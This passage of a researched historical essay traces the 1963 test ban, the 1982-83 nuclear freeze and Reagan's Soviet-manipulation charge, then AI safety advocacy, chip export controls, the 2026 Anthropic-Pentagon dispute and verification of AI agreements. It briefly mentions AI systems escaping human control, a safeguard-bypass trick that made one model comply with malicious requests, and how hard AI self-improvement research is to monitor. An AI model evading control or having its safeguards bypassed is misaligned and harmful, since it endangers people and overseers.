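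Teller testified against the treaty, arguing that the Soviet Union had learned a great deal from its huge tests of 1961 and 1962 and that the United States would need atmospheric tests to develop missile defenses. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, also opposed it. But in a Senate debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a supporter acknowledged that Teller disagreed, adding that "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller," and said that every witness before the committee except one thought the treaty's benefits outweighed its risks.

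The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were more important than Teller because their opposition could probably have defeated the treaty. They supported it on the condition that the government continue an aggressive program of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve its ability to detect Soviet violations. Kennedy accepted all four conditions. SANE campaigned for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 on September 24.

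The fear that the treaty would give the Soviet Union an advantage proved unfounded. According to Richards and Zavales, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, and the treaty doesn't seem to have held back weapons development by either superpower. In 1971 the United States even tested a missile-defense warhead of about five megatons deep under an Alaskan island. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but it disappointed people who had hoped it would stop the arms race, because testing and weapons development continued.

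By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built Penney's network.

### How much the scientists mattered

Rubinson argues in his dissertation, *Containing science*, that the American government consistently defeated scientists who opposed nuclear weapons. It questioned the loyalty of those who made moral arguments, such as Pauling, and countered those who made technical arguments, such as Bethe and Wiesner, by promoting scientists who could make equally technical arguments for the weapons. His argument fits the dispute over underground tests very well, but the treaty itself less well. Rubinson's later chapter describes the period around 1963 as the high point of the Pugwash scientists' influence in the United States.

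The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives them more credit. His book *Unarmed Forces*, according to a review by Abrams (2001), argues that networks of scientists and doctors influenced both governments, and traces how Khrushchev came to accept a test ban. But in his 2020 commentary in Kraft and Sachse, he points out that experts of equal standing often disagreed completely. Bethe's prestige gave him no advantage over Teller. Evangelista thinks public outcry, not scientific agreement, made governments deal with fallout.

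The claim about fallout seems right, which means Pauling and SANE probably did more for the treaty than their lack of official standing suggests. The government's advisers helped most by showing which kinds of test a treaty could cover without inspectors. They failed to win a complete ban partly because their own research had made cheating look easier than it was.

The treaty came into force on October 10, 1963. The same day, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize for 1962.

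The Pugwash scientists lost much of their access within about a year. Wiesner and a colleague asked President Lyndon Johnson to send a greeting to the September 1964 conference, as Kennedy used to, but Johnson's national security adviser refused. A State Department official had warned of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery" in an election year. The next month Dodd's subcommittee produced a second staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964). Johnson won the election in a landslide but remained nervous, saying he would be "destroyed" if Dodd called him weak toward the Communists.

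## The nuclear freeze movement and the claim of Soviet control, 1982 to 1983

After the test ban treaty of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons, and by 1980 each had enough to destroy the other many times over. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm, thought both countries should stop building more. In April 1980 she published a short paper called the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race".

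Forsberg asked the two governments for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. (The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* quotes the text to attack it.) *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* explains the reasoning that more warheads added nothing to either country's safety, and that newer weapons able to destroy the other side's missiles before launch made war more likely. A freeze would hold both arsenals where they were, and negotiators could then work on reducing them.

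### The size of the movement

By March 1982 more than a million people had endorsed a nuclear freeze in local and state referendums, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982). That month Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution. On June 12 supporters rallied in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. An FBI official put the crowd at about 500,000, while the Nautilus Institute's *Freeze* (2012) gives one million.

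On August 5, 1982, the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a substitute closer to President Ronald Reagan's policy. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982) describes the substitute and several other resolutions. In November the freeze was on the ballot in nine states, and eight voted for it. About a quarter of American voters took part, and *Nuking the Freeze* (The Harvard Crimson, 1982) calls the vote the closest thing to a national referendum the country had ever had.

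### Reagan's charge

Reagan made his charge four weeks before those ballots, in *Remarks in Columbus to Members of Ohio Veterans Organizations* (1982). The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) includes a clip of the speech in which he says that the people who inspired the movement wanted "the weakening of America" and were manipulating "many honest and sincere people". When reporters asked who the manipulators were, he said he "did not have any Americans in mind".

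At a press conference on November 11, a reporter asked Reagan for evidence of foreign involvement in the freeze movement. He said there was "plenty", and that there was "no question about foreign agents that were sent to help instigate" it and keep it going. He also repeated that the overwhelming majority of its supporters were sincere.

Reagan was claiming that foreign agents manipulated the freeze movement. He didn't say that any American supporter knowingly worked for Moscow. In the same answer, he also made a claim about the effect of a freeze. He argued that the Soviet Union "saw an advantage" in one because it was ahead in nuclear weapons, and that freezing first would weaken the American case for reductions.

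The next day a reporter asked President Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, what the administration would do about the infiltration. "Make the public aware of it," Speakes replied. The administration announced no prosecutions or tax inquiries, so its only official action was the president's accusation.

### Where the charge came from

At the same briefing, Speakes read out a list of sources so long that one reporter asked for the Dewey decimal numbers. The list consisted of State Department reports, a House committee report, studies by conservative groups, and articles in *Commentary*, *The American Spectator* and *Reader's Digest*. The transcript is in a White House aide's file at the Reagan Library, *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982* (1982). "Active measures" is the Soviet term for covert propaganda, forgery and similar work.

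The government documents gave the claim little support. According to a television report summarized in the same file, neither the State Department's report on the KGB (the Soviet intelligence service) nor the House report mentioned any involvement in the American freeze movement. Speakes dated the House report to February 1980, two months before Forsberg published her call. The Associated Press concluded that Reagan had apparently relied on allegations about Western Europe and on *Reader's Digest*, one of his favorite magazines (The Michigan Daily's *Reader's Digest source of Reagan claim* (1982)).

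The main article making this claim was *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* (1982) by John Barron, a *Reader's Digest* editor and former Navy intelligence officer. Barron argued that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had called for a freeze on February 23, 1981, and that Soviet front organizations had immediately begun campaigning for it. Less than a month later, American activists held their first national freeze conference at Georgetown University in Washington. Two Soviet guests attended, including Yuri Kapralov, a counselor at the Soviet embassy whom Barron identified as a KGB officer. Barron concluded that the KGB had "helped organize and inaugurate" the American campaign.

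Forsberg answered the article point by point in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. Her call had appeared ten months before Brezhnev's speech, and planning for the Georgetown conference had begun in September 1980. The organizers had invited the two Soviet guests to say publicly how Moscow might respond to a freeze. The guests weren't enthusiastic, she said, and urged Americans to ratify SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet arms treaty.

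Her dates refute the claim that Brezhnev's speech set off the campaign. Brezhnev had also proposed something much narrower than a freeze, a moratorium on new medium-range missiles in Europe. Barron himself conceded that the American idea of a freeze predated the speech, and traced it to a 1979 convention of Mobilization for Survival, a coalition of about three dozen groups that included the American Communist Party. That is better evidence that Communists were present early, but it doesn't show that they thought of the idea or persuaded the other groups to adopt it.

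Kapralov may well have worked for the KGB. Barron told the Washington Post that three intelligence or security services, which he wouldn't name, had confirmed it. But the people at Georgetown knew they were listening to a Soviet official.

### What the FBI told Congress

In July 1982, before Reagan said anything about manipulation, the House Intelligence Committee held closed hearings on Soviet active measures. According to the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" Testimony Released*, witnesses from the FBI and the CIA testified, as did Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB defector. Much of the testimony concerned Soviet forgeries, disinformation and agents of influence around the world. The committee published most of it late that year.

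Edward O'Malley, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, gave the most detailed evidence about the American peace movement. He testified that KGB officers had told their contacts to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets, and had asked for information about the movement's slogans and coalitions. A Soviet diplomat who worked on active measures was giving speeches to peace groups around the country.

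O'Malley also described the World Peace Council, based in Helsinki, as the largest Soviet front organization. He said the American Communist Party had set up the council's US branch, the US Peace Council, in 1979 and given party members the key positions. According to O'Malley, both councils and the party had helped to plan the June 12 rally. He called their involvement "significant" but said he "would not attribute the large turnout" to them.

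He testified that the KGB had secretly funded the American Communist Party. Records in Soviet archives opened in the 1990s confirmed this, including receipts signed by the party's leader, Gus Hall. These payments do not show that the Soviets also funded the freeze campaign. White House aides searched the testimony for passages that supported Reagan, and none of those they picked out mentions a Soviet payment to the campaign.

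O'Malley concluded overall that the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American movement, according to Time's *The KGB*. The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat, went a little further, saying the hearings provided "no evidence" that the Soviets "direct, manage or manipulate" the freeze movement. There was no evidence that the Soviets directed the movement, but O'Malley had given plenty of evidence that the KGB was trying to manipulate people.

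Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, told him in January 1983 that O'Malley's testimony "directly supports your statement." The testimony supported Reagan's claim of Soviet involvement in the New York rally, but not his claim that foreign agents had helped to create the movement. Kenneth deGraffenreid, the aide who prepared the material, called Reagan's statement "careful and limited" but recommended that the president say no more on the subject (memo in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983)).

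### The FBI report of March 1983

Boland then asked the FBI for a fuller study. On March 25, 1983, Representative C. W. Young, a Florida Republican on the committee, released an unclassified version of the 29-page report. Young said he wanted Americans to understand Soviet tactics, so he wasn't trying to clear the movement.

The FBI reported that the Soviet Union had increased its efforts over the previous two years. It said the KGB was trying to develop contacts with American religious figures and had collected biographical information on peace activists to see whether they might be "vulnerable to recruitment operations". The FBI also said the US Peace Council had "played an important role" in planning the June 12 rally.

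The FBI did not believe, "based on information available to us", that the Soviets had achieved "a dominant role" in the peace and freeze movements, or that they "directly control or manipulate the movement". The Associated Press story in The Michigan Daily (1983) presented this as contradicting Reagan, and it did contradict his picture of honest people doing what hidden manipulators wanted. The FBI's assessment still left room for indirect influence, since it ruled out only dominance and direct control.

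The FBI's evidence mostly concerned what Soviet officers were doing. To show that they had succeeded, the FBI would have needed to find something the movement did differently because of them, such as a demand it dropped or a rally that would otherwise have failed. Intelligence officers also have a reason to exaggerate their success to superiors, so even a KGB report claiming credit for the freeze would not have settled the matter. The ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI traced to China in 2026 pose the same problem.

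*The Wall Street Journal* made the best attempt to show that the Communists' efforts had an effect. Its editorial of December 20, 1982 cited O'Malley's evidence that the US Peace Council had reportedly tried to turn the rally's theme away from the Soviet Union and against the United States. The editors had seen no signs at the rally against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and suspected that the Communists had succeeded.

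That is possible, but Americans usually march to influence their own government, and a rally about nuclear weapons might have ignored Afghanistan anyway. The editors advised the movement to purge its Communists, as labor unions had once done. They didn't mention that senators had kept accusing SANE after it purged its own in 1960.

Some evidence also suggests that Moscow hadn't planned the movement. On November 23, 1982, twelve days after Reagan's press conference, government analysts who monitored foreign broadcasts finished a memo on how Soviet leaders and media had treated the freeze. They found that the movement's strength in the United States had seemed to surprise Soviet commentators that spring. Soviet leaders praised the movement in general terms but avoided endorsing its specific proposals. The commentators might not have known about a secret operation, but leaders running the campaign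 would probably have liked its proposals.

### Soviet efforts in Western Europe

The accusers had a much stronger case in Europe. In 1977 the World Peace Council and its allies began a campaign against the neutron bomb, an American warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while doing less damage to buildings. In April 1978 President Jimmy Carter put off producing it, and a Hungarian Communist official boasted that the campaign had been one of the most successful since the Second World War. The next target was NATO's plan to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe starting in late 1983, in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at European cities.

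European governments caught Soviet officers at work. Barron lists several cases:

| Country | What the government did | The allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, April 1981 | Expelled Vadim Leonov | Cultivated peace leaders and boasted that he could put 50,000 demonstrators on the streets within a week |
| Denmark, October 1981 | Expelled Vladimir Merkulov and arrested a Danish writer | The writer bought newspaper space with KGB money for an appeal signed by 150 artists and intellectuals |
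| Norway, November 1981 | Expelled Stanislav Chebotek | Offered bribes for letters to newspapers against the missiles |
| Portugal, January 1982 | Expelled two KGB officers | Tried to incite riots against NATO |

The Danish allegation, if true, would make the writer a Soviet agent, but Denmark never put the writer on trial. The 150 signers may still have believed every word of the appeal. Leonov was drunk when he made his boast, according to Barron, and may have been showing off.

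In a 1982 paper, NATO analysts concluded that the neutron bomb campaign had worked by attracting and uniting people who already had sincere misgivings about nuclear weapons. Time reported that Western intelligence experts thought the later movement against the NATO missiles was probably not Soviet-inspired, but feared that Soviet help had given it more momentum. A State Department official told the magazine that Moscow might have spent as much as $600 million on its peace offensive.

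Soviet propaganda could sometimes strengthen opinions that people already held. But in September 1983 the State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) still called the NATO missiles the principal target of Soviet efforts, and two months later NATO began installing them on schedule. Even Carter's decision on the neutron bomb isn't clear proof of Soviet success, because European leaders had refused to commit publicly to accepting the weapon.

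Barron and Reagan used evidence about Europe to support a claim about the United States, where the evidence was much weaker. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the freeze, was more careful. In a 1982 paper available from PolicyArchive, it called the American campaign a "cousin" of the European movement but conceded that "its roots are American".

### Whether a freeze would have helped the Soviet Union

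Reagan's claim about the effect of a freeze depended on the Soviet Union being "so far ahead", which was doubtful. The Texas Observer (1982) pointed out that Carter's outgoing officials had called the two countries "roughly equal in strategic nuclear power" in the Defense Department's annual report for fiscal 1982. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, replied that the Soviets had more modern and accurate weapons, which could be true even if the totals were similar.

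Barron's article reprinted an editorial from *The New Republic* that made a better version of the argument. The Soviet Union had 315 SS-20s in place in Europe, and the United States had not yet deployed any of its new missiles there. Reagan had offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviets dismantled the SS-20s. A freeze would have stopped the American missiles and left the Soviet ones in place, so Moscow would have had little reason to dismantle its own. The editorial also objected that nobody could verify a halt to production without inspectors inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow had consistently refused to allow them.

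Freeze supporters answered that a complete halt would be easier to verify than complicated limits, because any new missile would be a violation. They also thought a small imbalance in Europe didn't matter when both countries had thousands of other warheads. But the critics were probably right about the bargaining. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy all their missiles of this kind, including the SS-20s. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, deserves much of the credit, but a freeze in 1982 would have left the United States with much less to trade.

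### What protected the movement

The freeze campaign's best defense against the charge of Soviet control was that Forsberg's proposal would have stopped Soviet as well as American testing, production and deployment. The World Peace Council, by contrast, never criticized a Soviet weapons program. Anyone who accused Forsberg's supporters of following Moscow's line had to explain why they wanted something Soviet leaders wouldn't endorse. Their demand was strong evidence that they were independent, though it didn't show that a freeze was good policy.

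The supporters were also hard to portray as dupes. They included William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and George Kennan, the diplomat who first set out the policy of containing the Soviet Union. Jerome Wiesner and Linus Pauling, veterans of the test ban campaign, also endorsed the freeze. Hatfield, who had served with the Navy in China, told reporters that he had fought Communists there and had not "found one in the nuclear freeze movement."

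The freeze campaign drew members from churches, and no politician wanted to call them subversive. When a reporter asked White House spokesman Larry Speakes whether he was suggesting that subversion was behind the Catholic bishops' draft letter on nuclear weapons, he said no. The bishops approved the letter on May 3, 1983, by 238 votes to 9. It called for verifiable agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons.

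Members of Congress who saw secret intelligence were willing to contradict the president. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that no intelligence agency had ever made "the least suggestion" that Soviet influence was behind the movement. By contrast, few defenders of Owen Lattimore and Robert Oppenheimer could say they had read the files. Americans also remembered the 1950s, and Morton Halperin of the American Civil Liberties Union accused Reagan of "returning to the tactics of McCarthyism".

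### The House vote and what followed

In March 1983 the House debated the freeze again and adjourned without a final vote. In a letter of March 21, now in the Reagan Library (1983), an opponent of the freeze congratulated Leonard Holihan, chairman of the private Counter Freeze Committee, on helping to stop the movement "in its tracks" with the "powerful information" he had developed about it.

On May 4, however, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Democrats had gained 26 seats in the November elections, so the larger majority doesn't prove that the FBI report had changed minds. But Reagan's accusation had failed to frighten members away. His supporters won an amendment that would end the freeze if no agreement on reductions followed within a set time. Reagan still called the resolution "not an answer to arms control that I can responsibly support", according to NZPA's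 *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan*.

The resolution wasn't binding, and in October the Republican-controlled Senate rejected a freeze by 58 votes to 40. The government didn't stop testing, producing or deploying nuclear weapons. Three weeks after the House vote, some members who had supported the freeze voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. They could tell voters they favored a freeze while letting the buildup continue.

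The movement had more effect on what Reagan offered to negotiate. In March 1982 he pledged to seek large cuts in nuclear weapons, and a newspaper report reprinted by the Congressional Research Service described the pledge as "designed to stem drive for freeze". Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* also described his arms control offer as partly an attempt to reduce support for the movement. On November 22, eleven days after he had spoken of foreign agents, he gave a televised *Address to the Nation on Strategic Arms Reduction and Nuclear Deterrence* (1982). Reagan had wanted cuts before the freeze became popular, so the movement does not account for his whole policy, but it made negotiations harder for him to put off.

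Support for the freeze faded after 1984, when Reagan beat Walter Mondale, who had endorsed it, in a landslide. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE. Forsberg kept her standing as an expert. She won a MacArthur fellowship in 1983, and in 1995 President Bill Clinton appointed her to an advisory committee of the government's arms control agency.

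## How AI safety advocates answer the charge

Randall Forsberg could answer Reagan that her proposal would have stopped Soviet weapons programs along with American ones. Many AI safety advocates go further and campaign for tighter US controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China, a policy that would hold back only China.

### Keeping chips from China

A company needs large numbers of chips to train a frontier model, run it for customers, and do the experiments that lead to the next one. Anthropic's *2028*, a paper published in May 2026, argues that China can't make enough of them. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and can't produce high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

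A common objection is that a shortage of chips will force Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes experiments, which also need chips. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can do more of it.

Chinese laboratories have stayed close anyway, and Anthropic blames smuggling, rented computers abroad and the copying of American models. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. When the paper came out, US law covered chip sales but not remote use, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on banned chips in a data center in Southeast Asia. Anthropic thinks the US might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it closed these routes. The company doesn't explain how it arrived at those numbers, which are two or three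 times most estimates of the present lead.

Safety advocates now routinely ask for chip controls. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists them with transparency laws among the things "many safety advocates (including Anthropic)" have asked for. He backs two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safety laws, has also campaigned for tighter controls.

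The controls let these advocates turn the accusation around. They can argue that if slowing American companies helps China, selling China the chips it can't make surely helps it too. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The May paper warns that a Chinese victory could come "on the back of American compute".

Advocates' support for chip export controls is a good answer to the claim that they work for Beijing, since nobody who did would campaign to cut off its chips. It also partly answers the claim that their advocacy helps China, because tighter controls could slow Chinese companies while American ones slowed themselves. But China's present pace already reflects existing controls, so only tighter ones would slow it further, and they would take time to work because Chinese companies could keep using the chips they have.

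Anthropic's paper also comes close to making the kind of accusation safety advocates complain about. It says the main voices in China calling the controls futile seem to be party officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". That may be true, but Nvidia's executives have also criticized the controls. Sharing an opinion with Chinese state media doesn't make them agents of Beijing, and the same applies to opponents of data centers.

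### Nvidia's reply and current policy

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the controls hurt the United States. In his view, if American companies can't sell in China, Huawei gets the customers and the money to improve its chips, and the world's programmers may end up building on Chinese technology. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

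Beijing's behavior gives this argument some support. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, which suggests that officials wanted a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began and still can't make enough. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with the laboratories that would use the chips.

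The US government has changed its mind repeatedly. It halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Huang and Trump then arranged for Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200, routing the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff. Under such licenses, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of its Hopper chips, a line that includes the H200, in the quarter it reported on in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

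AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) describes a much tougher rule that the Commerce Department published on November 16, 2026. Overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China must get a US license within 90 days or risk losing access to chips. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the chips are going to an American company's data center in one of those countries. The rule therefore restricts the rented computers that Anthropic had complained about in May.

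The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. This was the company's decision, and the government had not withdrawn its approval.

All this has more obvious causes than safety advocacy. The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls in October 2022, months before the pause letter, and Republicans such as John Moolenaar wanted them for their own reasons. The November rule also came days after Huang resigned, following reports of an affair with a woman who worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. (Megaspeed says it obeys the law.) Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Huang had been a key driver of the argument for selling chips, and that the revelations had put that argument in question.

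They shouldn't have, at least not by themselves. Whether chip sales strengthen China depends on what China does with the chips, and Huang's private life has no bearing on that. If Megaspeed did divert chips, that would be relevant evidence that sellers can't control where chips end up. But some of the swing in opinion looks like guilt by association, this time helping people who want tighter controls.

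Trump said that one side in the dispute among his officials wanted friendship with China and the other a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable, according to AsiaOne. In September, he had been less tolerant of disagreement about data centers.

### Safety as a national security problem

Advocates also argue that the dangers they worry about are themselves security threats. A model that can find flaws in software could help an enemy attack the power grid. A foreign spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gets the whole model. A system that escapes human control would first threaten the country that built it.

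Amodei wants a law to address such threats. A qualified outside body would have to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report serious incidents promptly. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

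Government testing bodies are the main evidence that this argument works. The Trump administration took the word "safety" out of CAISI's name but kept the body. Britain likewise renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. CAISI has since given safety advocates useful facts about China. According to Anthropic, it found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. An official who cares only about beating China has a reason to fund such tests.

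Advocates have also recruited people with defense experience. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a former congressman and served as under secretary of the Army. In his essay, Amodei thanks Carson for comments, along with Jason Matheny, who once ran the intelligence agencies' research arm, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a Washington defense think tank. Their involvement makes it harder to call the proposals naive. But it is weak evidence that advocates have persuaded defense experts, because people can comment on a draft without agreeing with it, and Fontaine also sits on the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

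This approach carries a risk for the advocates. If they convince the military that AI is as important as a weapon, the military may want it without a supplier's restrictions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That happened to Anthropic in 2026. Few AI companies had done more to show their support for American power. Intelligence and defense agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

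The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon developed. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do in mass surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

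On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and told military contractors to end all business with it. Even the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic to keep Claude from helping people build nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to the company.

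Neither man accused Anthropic of helping China. But "betrayal" implies disloyalty, and the government had until then used the supply-risk label for foreign threats. One of the laws Hegseth used defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court that the government typically reserves the designation for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

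Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

This argument is right that a commander needs to know a tool will work. Thayer (2026) makes the point well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a strong reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude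 in its accounts department.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On August 27, Lin ruled for the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing, "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check." She found that Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticizing it.

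Four weeks later, a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. He also rejected the claim of retaliation because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and the company's support for AI regulation had played no part.

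The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws differ. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The law before Katsas covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so it can more easily cover a domestic company with inconvenient rules. But the judges also read the same events very differently. Katsas counted the refused requests against Anthropic. Lin noted that the company had promptly worked to fix a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Amodei had assured the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

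Judge Karen Henderson dissented from Katsas's ruling, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems better, because all the law's examples involve someone secretly or maliciously tampering with a product, whereas Anthropic had put its two restrictions in the contract.

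Both rulings remain in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but cannot impose the wider ban that Lin ruled against. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

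### Whether the record protected Anthropic

Anthropic's record didn't stop the Pentagon from designating it a supply-chain risk. The company added to that record on May 14 by publishing its paper on beating China, but the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation about three weeks later, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

The record did help in court. Lin used the security clearance and the work on Mythos as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, supported Anthropic before the appeals court, as did groups of former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials. Their support is good evidence that the company had persuaded part of the security establishment. But they were all former officials, and the company had not persuaded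 the people who could cancel the contracts.

The case is an imperfect test, because the contract dispute was about who controls Claude, and a company with no interest in AI safety might have had the same one. Still, it suggests that hawkish views on China do little to protect a company that refuses something the government badly wants. Robert Oppenheimer similarly lost his security clearance even though he had helped the government build the atomic bomb.

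### Verifying an agreement

Critics also say that China would cheat on any agreement to slow down, so verification researchers are trying to work out how the United States would detect the cheating.

Chips are the easiest thing to check. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave and record who buys them. They could also check roughly where a chip is by having a trusted computer send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software of this kind for customers who wanted it.

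Large data centers are also hard to hide. Satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and Epoch AI already uses such images to track some of the biggest.

It is harder to know what the chips are doing. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would declare how it trained each model, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips and repeat small pieces of the work to see whether the fingerprints matched. The sample could be small. If a company secretly used 5% of its chips for a banned project, inspectors who examined 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips, because the chance of picking none is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%.

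This only works for chips the inspectors know about. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month at typical efficiency and draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. But 10,000 chips could do the same work in under ten months on about 14 megawatts, which a large factory might use. Someone with smuggled chips who was willing to wait that long could probably hide the run from a satellite.

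Some limits on AI development may be impossible to verify, because inspectors can't monitor ideas and a better training method might fit on a few pages. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be especially hard to verify, since AI agents doing that research would write code and run modest experiments, which looks much like the ordinary work agents do for customers.

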